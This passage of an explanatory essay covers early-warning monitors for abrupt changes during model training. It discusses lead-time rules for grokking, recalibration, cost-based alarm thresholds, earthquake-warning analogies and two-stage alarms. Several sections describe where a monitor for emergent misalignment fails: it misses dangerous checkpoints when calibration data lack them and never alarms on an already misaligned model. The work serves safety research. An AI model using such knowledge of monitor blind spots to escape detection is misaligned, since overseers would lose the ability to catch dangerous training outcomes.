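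Howe then deliberately changed the learning rate and the batch size. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. An operator who expected the event 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm would have had to wait about 2,200 or 2,300 steps, and for more than 1,000 of those steps a correct alarm would have looked false.

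Both the batch size and the learning rate affected the gap, which also rules out two simple explanations. If the gap depended only on how much text the network had processed, halving the batch size would double it, but changing the learning rate would have no effect. If it depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, changing the batch size would have no effect.

What stayed more constant was the alarm's position within the run. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way from the start of training to the event, which gives a ratio rule:

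event ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe set the forecast interval at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a forecast of step 6,545, with an interval from 6,105 to 7,480. The table compares this with the fixed rule and includes a run that takes twice as long to reach the alarm.

| Alarm step | Fixed rule: forecast | Fixed rule: interval | Ratio rule: forecast | Ratio rule: interval |
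|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 6,475 | 6,325 to 6,625 | 6,545 | 6,105 to 7,480 |
| 11,000 | 11,975 | 11,825 to 12,125 | 13,090 | 12,210 to 14,960 |

The ratio rule works at more than one pace, but at the original pace its interval is 1,375 steps wide instead of 300, although the two forecasts are close. The events in all 30 of Howe's runs with identical settings fell within 1,750 steps of one another, so the wider interval adds fairly little to what could be predicted from the recipe alone.

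The ratio also makes the lead look steadier than it is. If an alarm always comes just before the event, the ratio is near 1 in every run, however much the lead varies. In Howe's 80 runs, the alarm came between 73.9% and 89.8% of the way to the event, so the lead varied by a factor of more than two and a half, from 10% to 26% of the time to the event.

Howe found the ratio after looking at the 80 runs, then fixed the interval and tested it on five new runs with a learning rate not used in the earlier runs. All five events fell inside the interval, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step. This is encouraging, but an interval with a true coverage of 55% would also contain all five about 5% of the time. The new negative runs produced no false alarms either, although Howe's totals suggest there were at most two such runs. The test changed only the learning rate, so it does not show that the ratio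 holds for other architectures or abilities.

Howe has no tested explanation for the ratio. The ratio rule also needs a meaningful step zero. When an operator fine-tunes an existing model or resumes training with new data, it is unclear whether to count steps from the start of the original training or from the change. If training resumes at step 100,000 and an alarm comes 5,500 steps later, counting from the change gives a lead of about 1,000 steps, while counting from the original start gives about 20,000.

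### What recalibration requires

If the score still ranks runs well after the recipe changes, the operator can keep it and move the threshold. If the ranking has deteriorated, as on the larger Qwen model, the operator needs to refit the score. If the pace of training has changed, the operator needs to remeasure the time between alarm and event, even if the threshold still separates the runs well.

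Runs without the event are enough to measure a new baseline and the false-alarm rate. Testing whether the monitor still detects the event requires runs in which it happens, and measuring the lead time requires a record of when each event happened and sufficiently frequent checks. Researchers also have to keep some of the new runs out of the recalibration and test on them, since a threshold will look better on the runs used to choose it than on others.

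Labelled examples can take a lot of work to produce. Nghiem and colleagues' calibration procedure takes 12 fine-tuning runs with 13 checkpoints each for each of their smaller models. At 72 answers per checkpoint, that means generating and grading 11,232 answers. This work is worthwhile only if the operator reuses the monitor for many runs that are similar enough.

The calibration runs also need enough dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor without harmful-advice data and then tested it on such data, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the reckless sports stories from calibration, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint from Llama, Qwen and Gemma. This left only three dangerous checkpoints in Llama's calibration data and none in Qwen's or Gemma's. Mistral still had 65, and its monitor missed only 1.9%.

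This failure was unavoidable for Qwen and Gemma. A random forest predicts averages of the values used to fit it, so if none of those values is above 6%, it cannot predict anything above 6%. If an operator recalibrated this type of monitor only on safe runs of a new model, it could never go off.

Sometimes recalibration is not enough. When fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model, the original monitor never raised an alarm, probably because it estimates danger from how far the activations move, and such a model is dangerous before they move at all. After recalibration, with the threshold for both alarm and danger set at 10% misaligned answers, the monitor flagged every safe checkpoint. With the threshold at 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones, but a model with 20% misaligned answers then counted as safe.

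For training from scratch, Howe recommends recalibrating after any change that could alter when the ability emerges. Recalibrating requires a new set of runs in which the event occurs and a new set of blocked runs. Howe acknowledges that developers of the largest models have only one run and no blocked run to compare it with. They would have to calibrate on smaller models, and moving from those to the large one is itself a change of recipe.

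## Choosing a threshold from costs and base rates

An operator who has calibrated a monitor for the current recipe still has to pick a threshold. They can't choose it from error rates alone, because a false alarm that triggers a short evaluation does much less harm than one that ends a long run. Boettiger and colleagues make this point about ecosystems, where balancing missed and false warnings is an economic question as well as a statistical one. They suggest combining ROC curves with decision theory, which compares options by their average cost.

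### The expected cost of a rule

The expected cost of an alarm rule adds up missed events, late alarms and false alarms, each weighted by its frequency and its price:

expected cost per run = p · (M − average V(L)) + (1 − p) · F · C

- p is the base rate, the share of runs in which the event happens.
- M is the loss from an event if nobody responds.
- V(L) is how much of that loss a response saves, after paying for itself, when the alarm comes L steps before the event. It is 0 for a missed event and can be negative for a late alarm, since the operator pays for a response that no longer helps.
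- F is the false-alarm rate, and C is the cost of responding to a false alarm.

The value of a lead depends on how long the response takes. Suppose a response takes 500 steps and then prevents the whole loss. A lead of 100 steps is useless, and a lead of 5,000 is little more useful than one of 500. The sustained rule of Wang and colleagues appears to have given leads of −226, 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps on its five grokking runs. Only three of those alarms came early enough for this response, and two would be early enough for a 1,000-step response.

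### The grokking counts as a decision

Suppose for now that any alarm before the event prevents the whole loss, and that a false alarm costs 1 unit. Then the total cost of each rule on Wang and colleagues' 17 test runs depends only on the cost of a missed event.

| Rule | Events missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 3 | Total if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
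| No alarm | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| One window above 20× baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 33 |
| Two windows above 10× baseline | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| One window above 5× baseline | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Compared with no alarm, the sustained 10× rule catches four events but raises six false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 6/4, or 1.5, times as bad as a false alarm. The 5× rule catches one more event than the 10× rule but raises five more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 5 times as bad. The 20× rule is never the single best choice, although it ties with no alarm and the 10× rule when a miss is exactly 1.5 times as bad.

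These sums leave out the value of a longer lead time. On the four runs that both rules catch, the 5× rule raises its alarm at least as early as the sustained rule. If the extra time were worth half a false alarm in each of those runs, or 2 false alarms in total, the 5× rule would be the better choice once a miss was more than 3 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 5 times.

The 500-step response also lowers the break-even ratio. The sustained rule then gives three useful warnings for six false alarms. If the 5× rule gave at least 500 steps of lead in all five runs, it would add two useful warnings and five false alarms, so it would be the better choice if one useful warning were worth more than 2.5 false alarms. Wang and colleagues report only a median lead for the 5× rule, so it is unclear whether its shortest leads are long enough.

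All these break-even figures are rough. The sustained rule's figure of 1.5 could be as low as 0.5 or as high as about 7 if the two error rates are at the far ends of their 95% intervals. On the other set of seeds, the rule never raised an alarm, so it did no better than having no monitor.

### When the event is rare

The test set had events in 5 of its 17 runs, probably a far higher rate than an operator would see for a dangerous change. At its operating point, the sustained rule caught 4 of the 5 events (80%) and raised false alarms in 6 of the other 12 runs (50%), so 4 of its 10 alarms were true. If those two rates held but only 1 run in 100 had the event, the rule would catch 8 of the 10 events in 1,000 runs and raise 495 false alarms, so about 1.6% of its alarms would be true.

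The break-even price rises as well. Moving to a more sensitive rule pays if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p)/p × (increase in false-alarm rate / increase in detection rate)

In the test set, (1 − p)/p is 12/5, which gives the earlier figure of 1.5 for the sustained rule. With the same monitor and threshold but a base rate of 1%, the ratio is 99, so a miss has to be more than 62 times as bad as a false alarm for the sustained rule to be worth using, and more than 206 times as bad for the 5× rule.

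At that base rate, and with detection still at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% for half of the alarms to be true. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 370 negative runs with no alarms.

### How people respond to repeated false alarms

An operator who receives 495 false alarms for every 8 true ones may stop responding. If the operator ignored half of all alarms at random, the sustained rule would lead to a response in only four of the ten runs with the event. If a false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next one, it does more harm than the wasted response alone, and a threshold chosen without counting that harm will be too low.

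The strength of this effect is uncertain. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* notes that false alarms can undermine confidence in any warning system. The US Geological Survey (USGS) suggests instead that alerts for weak shaking could train people for a damaging earthquake. Neither is a measurement of what people do after many false alarms. The effect probably also depends on how people are expected to respond, since opening a graph takes less effort than stopping a run and explaining the decision to colleagues.

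An automatic system responds to every false alarm, no matter how many came before, so the operator has to account for the total harm from those responses when setting the threshold.

### Earthquake alerts

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) calculates both sides of this choice for users who differ in r, the cost of the damage that an alert can prevent divided by the cost of acting on the alert. It simulates 10 million earthquakes across California and assumes an ideal system that immediately knows each one's size and location. Even then, some alerts are wrong, because the shaking at a given place typically differs from the expected value by up to a factor of two.

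Their formula for the share of losses that a warning system avoids can be written as

losses avoided = detection rate × (1 − 1/(r × share of alerts that are correct))

The table applies it to a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity. The study gives 28% and 80% for r = 100, and the other values in the last two columns follow from the formula.

| User acts if the probability of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false | Losses avoided, r = 100 | Losses avoided, r = 5 |
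|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | About 84% | 79% | 80% | About 4% |

The user with r = 100 does best at the lowest of these thresholds, although nearly four in five alerts are false. The user with r = 5 gains almost nothing at that threshold, because unnecessary responses use up nearly all the savings. For example, a printing firm has r = 5 if it can pay $200 to shut its presses down safely and avoid a $1,000 jam. Even a perfect system would cut the firm's losses by only 80%, because it would still pay $200 in every damaging earthquake.

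In general, acting is worthwhile when the probability of damage is above 1/r, which is 1% for the first user and 20% for the second. Each user needs to know only the ratio of the costs.

Raising the threshold can also shorten the lead time. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) assumes that nobody can tell early in an earthquake how large it will grow as it ruptures along a fault. The paper models a magnitude 8 earthquake that begins off the coast of northern California and ruptures towards San Francisco. An alert for shaking at 2% of gravity comes 48 seconds before shaking of that strength arrives. At thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, the warning shrinks to 33, 19 and 8 seconds.

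A user who is concerned only about the strongest shaking can still act on the 2% alert. It comes about 20 seconds into the rupture, and the 20% shaking arrives at about 75 seconds, so the user gets about 55 seconds of warning instead of 8. But most earthquakes that look like this after 20 seconds stop growing, so most of these alerts will be false for that user. Waiting until the strong shaking is nearly certain would avoid most of the false alerts, but it would also use up most of the warning time.

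Both studies describe idealised systems, so the percentages and times they report are upper limits for real ones. Their method is easier to apply to training runs than their numbers are. Seismologists have long records of how often earthquakes of each size occur, but few developers could give a base rate for abrupt changes in a new model.

### Cheap and costly responses

A monitor's best threshold can depend on the response it triggers. Saving a checkpoint or running a short evaluation can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false, but stopping a healthy run can waste most of the computing power it has already used. Responses to earthquake warnings vary even more widely in cost. Getting under a desk costs almost nothing, while an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, according to a figure that Minson and colleagues cite.

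Some developers already attach different responses to different thresholds. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes an alarm for sudden jumps in the training loss. It has two tiers:

- The alert tier looks at a short stretch of recent steps, has lower thresholds and sends staff a message.
- The restart tier looks at a longer stretch, has stricter thresholds, and both sends a message and automatically restarts training from the most recent checkpoint.

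Each tier checks whether the loss has stayed above a floor and whether it has reached a higher peak. The second condition prevents false alarms when the loss is high but stable.

This system can wait to react until a failure has begun because a training run, unlike an earthquake, can be returned to an earlier state. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on later models in the series, states that a restart from the latest checkpoint rewinds at most 250 steps, which also limits the training lost to a false alarm. The report also found that gradient size gave little warning of a jump in the loss, because it rose so close to the start of the jump that the rise may have been part of it.

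Regular checkpoints therefore change V(L). If an alarm comes 226 steps after an unwanted change and the operator saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, returning to the last checkpoint before the change means repeating fewer than 500 steps of training. A long lead matters most when the harm cannot be undone, for example if the model can act outside its training environment.

Stopping runs early is harder to justify. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested monitors meant to detect failing training runs early enough to save computing power. Each monitor's threshold was set to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. Excluding a rule that used part of the definition of failure, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures and saved an average of 20% of the planned training budget per failed run.

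A simple rule for jumps in the loss did much worse. It saved 4% of the budget per failed run but wasted 12% per healthy run by stopping runs that would have succeeded. If saved and wasted compute count equally, this rule saves more than it wastes only when over 75% of runs fail. For the best monitor, the break-even failure rate is at most 50% if its false alarms stay within the limit, since it would then waste at most 20% of the budget per healthy run. The break-even rate would be lower if the false alarms came late in training, when less of the budget remained.

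### Two-stage alarms

An operator can use a low threshold even when stopping the run is costly. Each alarm triggers a test, and the operator stops the run only if the test finds a problem.

Suppose a test identifies 90% of the runs with the event and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In the example of 1,000 runs with ten events, the sustained rule would send 503 runs to the test. The operator would stop the runs that the test flags, about 32 in total, of which about 7 would have the event. More than a fifth of the stops would be justified, compared with 1.6% if every alarm stopped a run.

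The first threshold should be low because the test cannot catch an event that never triggers it. With the 5× rule, the operator would test about 918 runs, some 415 more than before, and catch nine events instead of seven, but would also wrongly stop about 21 more runs. The monitor would then contribute very little, because the operator would be testing nearly every run.

The calculation assumes that the alarm and the test make independent errors. If the same harmless change triggers both, the test removes fewer false alarms. The restart tier in *K2-V2* applies stricter thresholds to the same loss, so it is not an independent test. When the alarm is based on the model's activations, evaluating the model's answers comes closer to one.

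A behavioural test may also be run too early to detect the change. If an alarm comes 1,000 steps before grokking, test accuracy will still be low, so an accuracy test will find nothing, which shows only that the change has not happened yet. The operator has to repeat the test until the change arrives or choose one that measures the precursor.

The test also uses up lead time:

time left = lead − delay before the alarm reaches the operator − duration of the test − time needed to respond

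Minson and colleagues make the same calculation for earthquakes. If the system takes 2 seconds to issue an alert and the user needs 3 seconds to act, any warning shorter than 5 seconds is useless. In the grokking runs, if a test took 300 training steps and the response took another 200, only three of the five alarms would come early enough.

The misalignment monitor of Nghiem and colleagues has a median lead of zero, which leaves almost no time for a test. If training continued for 10 steps during the test, the result would arrive before the measured crossing in only one of the 24 dangerous runs. Pausing training would preserve the lead, but every false alarm would then leave the hardware idle during the test.

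### An alarm that changed the training

A correct alarm is worth something only if the response to it helps. Wang and colleagues tested one response, halving the learning rate, in runs with weight decay at 1. They compared three ways of timing it, with ten runs each:

- at step 4,000 in every run
- at a random step within a fixed window
- when the sustained rule raised its alarm

One of the ten runs with alarm-triggered halving failed to grok, while all the runs with fixed or random timing grokked. Alarm-triggered halving sped up grokking marginally at most, and none of the three methods reliably sped it up. Wang and colleagues conclude that being able to monitor a transition does not mean that acting on the alarm will help.

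The 10% failure rate comes from one failure in 10 runs, so it is weak evidence of how often this response does harm. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If one of the 30 runs would have failed regardless of timing, it had a one-in-three chance of being in the alarm-triggered group. The fixed schedule was also an easy comparison, because its halving came on average 773 steps after grokking, too late to prevent the event.

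The alarm-triggered version could still plausibly do harm, because networks in the earlier experiment with disturbed weights were more sensitive when the score was high, which is when the alarm goes off. V(L) for this response is close to zero or negative at every lead, so changing the threshold would not help, and an operator who wanted to speed up grokking would have no reason to accept any false alarms.

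### Events too severe to price

One objection to this method is that it requires estimates of losses that nobody can estimate. A developer can estimate the cost of repeating 250 steps of training, but has no comparable figure for the harm from a model that becomes dangerous and goes unnoticed. The base rate may be just as uncertain, and when the calculation multiplies a very large loss by a very small probability, modest changes in either can change which threshold is best.

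Any threshold implies a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, even if nobody writes it down. An operator who expects the event in 1% of runs and picks the sustained grokking rule over the other rules is treating a miss as being as bad as 62 to 206 false alarms. If the operator thinks a miss is much worse than that, the threshold is too high. A fixed limit on false alarms, such as one per five healthy runs, also implies a judgment, which is that catching more events is not worth exceeding the limit.

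The reply is correct, but it gives less guidance than it seems to, because the number of false alarms that a threshold implicitly treats as equal to one miss depends on the base rate. If the event happens in 1 run in 10,000, the same choice of threshold equates a miss with between about 6,000 and 21,000 false alarms. Two people who assume different base rates can therefore agree on a threshold while disagreeing a hundredfold about how many false alarms a miss is worth, and the calculation cannot be used to determine who is right.

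However, a rough range is often enough. In the 17 grokking runs, the sustained rule is the best choice whenever a miss is between 1.5 and 5 times as bad as a false alarm, so an operator who is sure only that it is two to four times as bad can choose that rule.

For very severe events, evaluating every run on a fixed schedule can also be better than using any threshold. Suppose the event happens in 1% of runs, a miss is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary evaluations, and an evaluation after an alarm would reliably prevent the loss. The 5× rule would avoid an evaluation in only 1 of 12 negative runs. Evaluating every run would therefore be better if the rule missed more than about 0.8% of events, and five detections in five runs are far too few to rule that out.
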